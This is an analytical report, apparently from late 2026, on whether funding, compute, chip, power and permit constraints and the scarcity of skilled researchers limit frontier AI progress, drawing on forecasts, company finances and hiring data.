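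It could also be shorter, because developers who can't buy more compute have a stronger reason to save it. Good ideas don't always need big experiments. By OpenAI's count, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used about one twenty-thousandth of the compute that went into AlphaGo Zero the same year. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of AlphaFold. It transformed protein structure prediction after a few weeks of training on 16 of Google's AI chips.

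Lohn and Musser still doubted that efficiency could make up for the loss. By 2018, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with one twenty-fifth of the compute, but over roughly the same period the compute used in the largest projects had grown 300,000-fold. Developers had also already been looking hard for savings, so to compensate for a freeze they would have to find them even faster. The transformer suggests that an idea that was cheap to discover can be expensive to exploit, and in that case a freeze would slow the use of ideas more than their discovery.

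### Whitfill's model of a compute slowdown

The model by Whitfill and colleagues, introduced in the first section, assumes the strongest possible need for experiments. It forecasts AI's time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The best AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

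The model starts from two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms *A*:

Y = F(A × C)

In the second, the quality of the algorithms improves at a rate that depends on *E*, the compute that researchers use for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help and *β* how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Researchers themselves do not appear in the equation. If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, the algorithms eventually improve at *λ/β* times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute. The time horizon then grows in proportion:

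growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of compute

They treat *c* as a constant because time horizons and compute both grew at roughly steady rates from 2018 to 2025. For OpenAI, the two rates were nearly equal. If compute grows half as fast as before, a time horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen.

Under the same assumption, the spending freeze in the example slows progress far more. Compute grows 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, so it doubles about 27% as often. Progress in methods slows by the same proportion, and the thousandfold rise in effective compute takes about 11 years, compared with 4.8 in the simple calculation. The simple calculation assumes that research on methods needs no additional compute, while this model assumes that it needs only compute. Both assumptions are extreme, so on the example's figures the rise would probably take between 4.8 and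 11 years.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending on compute, in which compute grows at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterward and that hardware would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. Under these assumptions, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, while the delay for week-long tasks is about two years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins, so AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time arrives seven years late.

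Whitfill and colleagues tested their model by comparing AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 family and within Qwen 2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Models in each family use the same methods and differ only in compute. In both families, a given percentage rise in compute lengthened time horizons by about the same percentage, as their model requires. But two families are limited evidence, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. When the researchers accounted for this leveling off, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

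Leaving out researchers changes the result only slightly. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If we include that growth, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

A more serious problem is that the historical data are two nearly straight lines, one for compute and one for time horizons. Any other input that grew steadily over those years would fit just as well, so the data can't show that compute caused the growth in time horizons. Progress may not have been steady either. Ho and colleagues note that METR's figures suggest the doubling time of time horizons fell from seven months to four in 2024. On Ho and colleagues' own scale, the best models began to improve almost twice as fast in about April 2024. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out some months later, and Ho and colleagues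 think they probably explain why progress over the following year was slightly faster than the earlier trend. Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with one steady trend, so progress seems to have sped up without a matching rise in training compute. Compute for experiments may have grown faster at the time, but strict proportionality between compute growth and progress looks doubtful.

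The projected dates also depend on a spending plan that OpenAI can revise at any time, and they would no longer apply if AI began to speed up research on its own software. The model gives good reason to think that a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress by years, but the exact number is very uncertain.

### Earlier forecasts that the money would run out

In December 2016, Hanson, whose argument about investment capital appears in the first section, predicted the end of the boom in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that most firms that thought they wanted advanced machine learning really needed simple statistics on cleaner data, and that deep learning helped mainly with a few very large prediction problems. He concluded that, to the extent that the boom depended on hopes of remaking the economy, it "must soon bust", but he set no date or budget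 limit.

Ten years later it has not. Hanson assumed that deep learning's value would come from better predictions for ordinary firms, but developers later sold language models that write and program. He said that a real transformation would show up as huge new revenue streams, which is a sensible test, and Epoch AI reports rapid revenue growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic. His claim that deep learning could not remake the world economy within two decades can't be confirmed until 2036.

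Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when spending would reach its limits. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and estimated that, at the growth rate OpenAI had reported, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A private company might spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the entire research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years, between early 2022 and early 2023. The US government might spend $200 billion, which is about 1% of national output and roughly the share that went to the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach that limit a year or two later. Much cheaper special-purpose chips could extend the trend to ten years in total.

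Spending came nowhere near either limit. GPT-4's training run cost about one five-hundredth of Carey's private maximum. Compute had fallen behind the trend long before GPT-4. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about twice as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero, but would have taken several hundred times as much at the old pace. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, returning to the trend would have required an experiment about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Large companies could have paid that, so a worldwide shortage of money did not end the trend.

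Carey was right that tenfold growth could not last, and he had said it might stop early if AI proved less useful than people expected. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was further off. He told a congressional committee in 2018 that he expected the trend to continue for five more years. The mistaken assumption was that growth would keep its pace until it hit a budget limit.

Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022. On the same trend line, a single training run would cost more than the output of the US economy by June 2026. If the price of computing halved every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out sooner, since by the end of 2025 one run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and possibly already had.

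Growth had already fallen behind the trend by GPT-3, which by their own figures used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line predicted. They nevertheless wrote that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. They were right that such growth had to end, but they also expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Instead, compute kept growing very fast, though more slowly than before. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. The old trend would have reached that size in the autumn of 2022.

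They also reported doubts that developers could spread a transformer's training over many more chips. One of the largest models of 2021 used 4,480 chips. The largest known AI data centre now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, although its owner may not use all of it for one training run.

The same arithmetic applies to the slower trend. Cottier and colleagues expected the first billion-dollar training run by about the start of 2027. If costs then kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a trillion-dollar run would come in mid-2032. Chip supply may limit growth before then. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they can't increase that share, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. With yearly capital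 expenditure on AI already close to $1 trillion, Epoch AI thinks that speeding up chip production enough to sustain the trend would require dramatic economic changes.

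## Is money a limit on leading AI developers at the end of 2026?

Earlier forecasts that the money would run out were premature, but by the autumn of 2026 several of the companies that build data centres for AI were spending more cash than their businesses brought in, and their investors had begun to object. Most of these companies could still raise the difference. Among the leading developers, OpenAI had visible trouble raising money, but even it probably had enough for another year or more.

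### Spending more than the business earns

Hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, own much of the compute that AI developers use. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds up Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle's capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips). The five spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. Their spending that quarter exceeded the cash from their operations by $31.8 billion, and only Microsoft generated enough to cover its own.

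Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital expenditure. Singh (2026) reports in *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* that it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. Amazon had a deficit of nearly $35 billion, compared with a surplus of $430 million a year earlier. Alphabet had its second negative quarter in a row. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over.

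A company in this position isn't necessarily in trouble. It can use its savings, borrow or sell shares, and its data centres may earn money for years after it has paid for them. But it now depends on investors, who became less willing to fund such companies in late October. Alphabet's shares fell by about 12% on 29 October, their worst day on record, though disappointing search revenue was part of the reason. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.7% over the month.

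Lenders also grew more nervous. Singh reports prices for credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. At the end of October, insuring $10 million of Alphabet's debt for a year cost about $84,000. The price for the chip company Broadcom was about $175,000, a record, and the price for SpaceX, which also has an AI business, was about $267,000. Alphabet's price implies that investors still think it is unlikely to default.

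On 30 November the credit-rating agency Moody's compared spending with income for the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips. According to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* (2026), the six companies are expected to spend about $800 billion in 2026, and they generated $644 billion after dividends in the twelve months to June. The $156 billion gap is only a rough guide to how much outside money they need, because the two figures cover different periods.

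The five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of debt in the middle of the year, by Moody's measure. They had also made $2.8 trillion of commitments that this measure mostly leaves out, including about $1 trillion in data centre leases that had not yet begun. Moody's thinks most of them can take on more debt, but warns that if cash keeps lagging behind investment, more expensive borrowing could eventually slow their spending, especially at the financially weaker companies.

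### Has spending peaked?

Bank of America surveyed fund managers from 6 to 12 November. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026) reports that 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. That was up from 30% in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* (2026). A record 38% thought companies were investing too much, and the managers reduced their holdings of technology shares by more than in any month since June 2006.

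This is good evidence of investors' mood but weaker evidence about compute, because one company could announce a cut while the others together added more than it removed. Customers seemed calmer than investors. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to reduce their AI budgets, but the survey ran between May and July, before the sell-off. Other banks were also more optimistic than Bank of America's respondents. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley thought the AI spending boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk".

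The investment bank Jefferies wrote in early November that the spending cycle "may have peaked", or at least entered a correction. According to the Tribune's *AI investment cycle may have peaked, Jefferies warns* (2026), the bank based this mainly on rising borrowing costs and the market's reluctance to fund more AI investment. Spending had not fallen, and Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $202 billion in the third quarter, 108% more than a year earlier. As recently as July, Jefferies still considered the race to spend far from over, according to NDTV Profit's *Memory Over Big Tech?*.

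Analysts on average expect those four companies to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, though Jefferies suspects the total will be lower. JPMorgan expects all capital expenditure on AI to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off, according to the Greek business site ot.gr. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a consensus forecast in which hyperscalers' spending rises from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $2 trillion in 2030, with growth slowing sharply in 2027.

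These totals are hard to compare because they count different companies and different kinds of spending, but they all imply that growth will slow. An increase from $800 billion to a little over $1 trillion is growth of about a quarter or a third, after a year in which quarterly spending more than doubled. Apollo's figures work out to growth of about 19% a year.

A slowdown in spending growth may matter more for AI progress than the level of spending. In the earlier example, rising spending supplied about two-fifths of the growth in effective compute. If spending levels off at a trillion dollars a year, that contribution eventually disappears, even though the total is a record and no company has cut its budget. Limited funding could therefore slow AI progress without anything like an AI winter.

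### Who can still raise money

Several companies raised large sums while share prices were falling. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that in the last week of October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. In the first week of December, Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares.

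The clearest evidence against a general shortage of money is Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November. The company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of shares, the most in any public offering. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the previous record, set by SpaceX in June, at about $75 billion, and the next largest at $26.5 billion. Investors paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had first proposed. The price then rose on a day when the wider market fell sharply.

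About $79.4 billion of the proceeds went to Anthropic itself. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, and Observer reports that Anthropic expected about $104.8 billion in total after costs. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, or about $25 billion a year. The new money would cover four years of that spending even if Anthropic had no revenue. But it had revenue of $33.2 billion in the same period and an operating loss of only $1.3 billion, so revenue already covers most of its operating costs.

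Some of this money comes from Anthropic's suppliers, which makes it less independent than it appears. Google and Nvidia, which sell Anthropic computing services or the chips those services run on, are each investing $10 billion, and part of that may come back to them as sales. Google's purchase also counts towards a commitment it had already made. If demand for chips fell, these investors would earn less just when Anthropic might need more money from them. Still, public investors supplied about three-quarters of the total, despite having just seen a month of bad news about AI shares.

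Smaller companies have a harder time borrowing. Ma reports that borrowing costs have soared for "neoclouds", firms such as CoreWeave that mostly rent out AI computing, and that some may have to pull back. CoreWeave's finance chief put its cost of borrowing at 7% to 7.5%. Higher borrowing costs for these firms could concentrate compute among the companies with the strongest finances, even if total spending stays fairly high.

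### OpenAI

OpenAI first sought $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then cut the target to about $20 billion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. Backers from the United Arab Emirates were likely to invest the most.

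OpenAI's revenue also stopped growing, according to an early December Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook for the quarter. People familiar with the matter blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. The day after the report, shares of Nvidia and its rival AMD fell by roughly 8%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon Shares Dip Nearly 2% as AI Sell-Off Spreads to Big Tech*.

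On 8 October Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors its true annualized revenue was almost $50 billion. Annualized revenue projects a short period over a whole year, often by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. Reports from late September had put the figure at nearly $70 billion, which was wrong or at least misleading. The $20 billion difference was therefore not a loss of sales that autumn.

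A person familiar with the matter attributed the error mainly to an attempt to produce a figure comparable with Anthropic's, according to the Reuters report carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Anthropic counts sales that cloud companies such as Amazon make on its behalf, but OpenAI normally leaves such sales out. A source quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) similarly said that the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships.

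According to the other account, in Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*, investors calculated the number themselves. They had estimated annualized revenue of $40 billion in August, and later heard that revenue had grown by about 70%. Together these give $68 billion, the figure CNBC had reported. The match suggests this account is right, but the two accounts could both be true if the growth rate came from the broader way of counting. The difference in accounting also means that Anthropic's lead in revenue is probably smaller than the two companies' published figures suggest.

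CNA (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If all of that is available as cash, it would last about three years at the planned rate.

But the plan assumes that revenue will reach $105 billion in 2027. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and costs didn't change, OpenAI would burn $95 billion that year, $55 billion more than planned, and its reserves would last little more than a year. This is pessimistic, since serving fewer customers would cost less and the company could cut other spending. Even so, a missed revenue target would force a choice on OpenAI much sooner than you would expect from the size of its reserves.

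OpenAI also has much larger bills after 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told prospective partners in July that it expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Excluding the $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion, about $100 billion more than OpenAI had in September. OpenAI planned to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure over the same period. Partners that build data centres and recover the cost later bear much of that expense, so OpenAI depends on their credit as well as its own.

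Money could therefore plausibly limit OpenAI from 2027, particularly if its sales don't recover. The case that money limits Anthropic is much weaker, because Anthropic raised about as much in one offering and the accompanying private sale as OpenAI appears to need by 2030.

### Power, memory and permits

Even a developer with unlimited money could not buy all the compute it wanted at once. Moody's expects demand for AI computing to stay strong in 2027 but thinks shortages of chips and power will make American data centres slower and more expensive to build. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and customers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers can supply in 2027 and 2028. A new grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Some American projects plan to generate their own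 power instead.

Local opposition to data centres adds a political limit. After the American elections in November, investors began to expect more trouble getting permits, including from local referendums and state regulation. Hospodářské noviny's *Sledujeme první větší trhliny v AI boomu?* argues that this may have little effect on capacity already under construction but could slow expansion in later years. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm that Ma cites, considers a nationwide pause on new data centres unlikely and expects state and local governments to have more influence than Congress.

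Access to chips can limit AI developers that have money to spend, and Chinese companies are an unusually clear example. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The developer Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model. Another, Moonshot AI, warned that the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027, but now has to consider spending up to half of that budget on Chinese chips, which are also in short supply.

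Prices can help show whether developers are limited by money or by chips and power. A shortage of money should leave suppliers with spare chips and push prices down, while a shortage of chips or power should push prices up. In MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog*, CoreWeave's finance chief says customers are renewing contracts for its older chips at 30% to 50% above the original price. But he was trying to reassure investors, and The Information has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. The evidence is therefore mixed, and some customers may be short of chips while others are short of money.

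The limits also affect one another. A memory shortage raises the price of memory, so the same budget buys less compute. If hardware prices rise by a quarter, a company that spends a quarter more gets no more hardware than before. Some of the recent growth in capital expenditure may reflect such price increases, and a shortage of components can look like a shortage of money in a company's accounts.

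A squeeze might even make the boom last longer. Ma quotes Ed Yardeni, an experienced market analyst, who thinks financial, physical and political limits are "healthy" because they encourage companies to use capital more carefully and reduce the risk of overbuilding. If he is right, slower growth now makes a later collapse less likely, and developers might lose little compute over several years. He also expects the hyperscalers to keep their access to finance, but that is less certain.

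### From a financing squeeze to a smaller training run

A fall in share prices takes time to affect training runs. First, lenders charge more or investors commit less. Companies then sign fewer new leases and order fewer chips, but they must still pay for what they have already ordered, and data centres that are already financed and under construction still open. The amount of new compute falls only after those are complete, leaving a developer with less than it had planned for its next large run. The model from that run comes out some months later.

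If other builders are in a similar position to CoreWeave, a funding squeeze that began in late 2026 would mostly affect the compute that arrives in 2028. CoreWeave says it needs less than $5 billion of new capital at its parent company to build everything its customers have already ordered for 2027. It has about $9 billion of infrastructure under construction, expects $9 billion in advance payments from customers, and can draw on about $5 billion of loans already arranged. This timing is inferred from construction plans, because nobody seems to have directly measured how long a squeeze takes to affect training runs.

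Another reason for the delay is that capital expenditure pays for additional chips, while developers keep the ones they have. Suppose that spending doubled every year until it reached $800 billion in 2026, that a constant share went on chips, and that a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute each year. If no chips went out of use, total compute grew 2.8-fold a year. If spending then rises to $1 trillion in 2027 and stays there, total compute grows 2.1-fold in 2027, 1.7-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029, and the rate gradually approaches 1.4. If spending instead fell by half to $400 billion in 2027, total compute would still grow by about 45% that year.

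So tighter financing is likely to slow the growth of compute for years without reducing total compute. Actual growth would be somewhat lower than in this example, because chips wear out and shortages may slow improvements in price-performance.

The size of a developer's largest training run need not track its total computing power. The developer can give that run a larger share of its chips if it accepts smaller experiments or slower service for customers. A developer short of cash may instead move chips from training to serving paying customers. OpenAI could face that choice well before 2028, since it can reassign its chips much faster than a builder can finish or abandon a data centre.

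The Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI's missed revenue target mentions no model or training run that the company cancelled for lack of money, and OpenAI was preparing new models for markets such as cybersecurity. This is weak evidence that money was not limiting OpenAI, because a company about to sell shares to the public has little reason to announce such a cancellation, and the public may never learn of a training run that a developer quietly made smaller.

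## Does a shortage of skilled researchers slow AI?

Researchers who can train the largest models are so scarce that even a company with plenty of money may be unable to hire the ones it wants. This shortage probably slows AI somewhat, but much less than one would guess from their pay. If funding tightened, most of these researchers would probably move to other companies before leaving the field.

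### Why money cannot quickly buy researchers

A doctorate in computer science usually takes about five years, and few new graduates have ever trained a large model. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* calls the knowledge they lack a "recipe", which includes how large to make the model, how to mix its training data, which training route to take, and many small tricks. People learn the recipe by trial and error, and only a few companies have enough chips for them to do so. One headhunter told the article's reporters that about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training run, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model. Perhaps only a few hundred people can build leading systems at scale, according to Forbes Croatia's *Velike tehnološke tvrtke žele privući najbolje stručnjake*. These numbers are impressions, and headhunters benefit when employers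 believe talent is scarce.

Funding limits also limit talent, because people learn by working on large training runs. The number of experienced people grows quickly while many companies can afford such runs, and would grow more slowly if fewer could.

Hiring more researchers also brings diminishing returns, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Suppose two companies each make ten discoveries a year and keep them secret. If five are the same, the world gains fifteen discoveries, not twenty. Economists often represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of one-half, four times as many researchers only double the pace of discovery. The right power for AI research is uncertain, but leading developers keep secrets and pursue similar goals, so they probably duplicate a lot of each other's work.

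### What researchers said in 2022

The best direct comparison of talent and compute is *The Main Resource is the Human*, a survey report by Musser and colleagues that CSET published in April 2023. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the same survey in more detail. CSET gathered the addresses of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or held AI jobs in industry. In mid-2022, 533 of them (under 2%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Of the 410 who finished it, two-thirds worked at universities and 120 in industry.

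| Question | Talent or researchers | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to your most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First spending priority if your budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

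The 90% figure is less informative than it looks, since hardly anyone would call skill unimportant to their best work. The budget question is more useful because respondents had to choose, and most chose to hire. They also rejected and abandoned projects for lack of researchers more often than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. But when asked about the whole field rather than their own projects, respondents put compute well ahead of the number of researchers. Both answers can be right, since a professor with four students may badly need a fifth while the field advances mainly through a few groups using far more chips.

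These answers may apply less today, because they came before ChatGPT and the spending boom that followed, and mostly from people who had never worked on a leading model. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was limiting progress towards more general models, but they thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. In an opinion article, Musser (2023) urged commentators to consider the whole field and not just a few "important but anomalous language models". That was reasonable advice about research grants, but those models are the ones that matter for advanced AI, and the companies that build them now spend most of their money on compute.

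EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.2 billion on personnel. Some of that compute served customers, so the ratio of compute to personnel spending is probably lower for research alone. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) put labour at 29% to 49% of leading developers' costs. These figures don't show whether a shortage of compute or of talent would slow a company more, but the survey respondents' preference for talent probably doesn't carry over to the leading developers.

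### How fast can a developer hire?

AI developers have expanded their staff quickly despite the shortage. In 2023, OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300, according to The Information. OpenAI had about 4,500 by March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by year-end, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026*. Anthropic grew about 2.7-fold a year, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026.

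Most of these people are not researchers. Epoch AI found that both companies advertised more jobs in sales and related work than in any other category. Public headcounts rarely separate researchers from other staff, and companies differ in what they outsource. People in AI, a tracker that does count research staff, estimates that Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% and that the median researcher there had joined only 0.8 years earlier, as cited in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026).

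A company that can more than double its research staff so quickly does not face a general shortage of capable people, though it may still lack people who can direct the largest runs. The shortage of engineers may ease further as AI does more of their work. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

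### What high pay shows

In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join its new superintelligence laboratory. Anthropic's cofounder Ben Mann said the offers were real. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

These companies also pay ordinary employees extremely well. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. That was 34 times the average for comparable technology companies in the year before they went public. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's personnel costs exceed $100,000 per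 employee per month. In China, an algorithm researcher told Wallstreetcn's reporters that the least an ordinary researcher would accept had risen to 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), from 1 million yuan the year before.

Pay like this is strong evidence that a few people are scarce, but weak evidence that AI would progress much faster with more of them, because pay depends heavily on the size of the compute budget. If a researcher makes a $1 billion training run 2% more efficient, the company saves $20 million and can sensibly pay several million for the help. But in the first section's example, effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year, so a 2% gain equals about three days of growth.

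Some people contribute far more than 2%, as the inventors of the transformer did. But employers can't tell in advance who will have the next such idea, so they bid for anyone who might.

Companies also pay to keep people away from rivals. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies base their offers on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, the total number of researchers in the world stays the same. People in AI counted 778 research scientists joining Meta in a year and 785 leaving, a net loss of seven.

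Researchers who change companies can still speed up the field, because they take their knowledge of how to build models with them. Wallstreetcn gives the example of Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's work on models that handle images and video as well as text. ByteDance hired him in 2024 for a salary of at least 10 million yuan. According to the article, he quickly made a breakthrough there that later supported Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. A developer that is behind can therefore improve suddenly after one good hire, but this is mostly catching up and doesn't mean that the best AI has made a sudden jump.

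### Where researchers come from and go

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. International students earned nearly 60% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in the past decade, according to NSPC Batten (2026). According to one tracker it cites, 72% of Chinese-educated AI researchers work at American institutions.

That supply may be shrinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since the 2010s. This figure counts only new arrivals, so the total number in the country could still be growing. Better jobs elsewhere may explain part of the fall.

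Visa rules have also become stricter. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on many new petitions for the H-1B visa, which employers use to bring in skilled foreign workers. OpenAI could easily pay that, but a university or a young start-up might not be able to. The fee probably concentrates talent in rich companies more than it slows them down. A researcher who can't enter the United States may also do similar work elsewhere, though usually with fewer chips.

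People often move between AI companies. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* cites figures SignalFire published in 2025 on the share of employees still at each company two years after joining: 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic had the highest rate even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers, so money is not the only thing that attracts researchers. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*, which draws on press reports, counts twelve researchers who left OpenAI for Meta that year. In 2026 the reported moves were mostly towards OpenAI and Anthropic, which hired well-known people from Google DeepMind. Press reports favour famous names, so they are weak evidence about ordinary researchers.

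### Where would people go in a funding squeeze?

In a funding squeeze, pay would probably fall before many researchers left. Much of it is in stock, so it falls with share prices. A researcher whose yearly package dropped from $3 million to $1 million would find few other employers willing to pay even $1 million. Lower pay would also let developers hire more people with the same money, which would offset part of the squeeze.

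Anthropic's longer-serving employees are unusually well protected against a fall in its share price. They hold options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*, and the company listed at $83. The price would have to fall by more than 96% from there before the average option became worthless. Recent hires are more exposed because their awards assume a much higher share price.

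Researchers who left the field would slow it the most, because nobody else would immediately get their skills. A new downturn would probably affect beginners first, as the slump after the 1980s boom did. It would hardly affect the largest training runs at first, but some years later the field would have fewer people ready to lead them.

Experienced researchers seem more likely to move to a richer company. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its listing, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would cover about twenty years of personnel costs at the rate of the first half of 2026, although much of the money will go on compute. Large companies were already drawing people back from start-ups during the boom. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira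 Murati, for OpenAI in January 2026. By August they had moved again, to Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*. Some large companies buy whole start-ups for their staff, as TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* describes.

If weaker developers close and their researchers join stronger ones, AI progress may barely slow. It could even speed up a little, because colleagues can share results that rivals would have had to rediscover. Either outcome depends on the stronger companies having enough compute for the new researchers.

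China offers a partial preview. Recruiters quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) say that fewer teams are still pre-training their own general models, and that only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on it. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the largest internet companies over the past year. Some joined rivals, and others founded specialized start-ups or went to help traditional industries use AI. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Top pay was still rising and demand for AI applications was booming, so a squeeze on spending does not fully explain these moves.

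New companies competing with the leaders need investors who will wait a long time for revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever cofounded in 2024, reached a valuation of about $32 billion without a commercial product. If funding became scarce, few founders could raise money on such terms.

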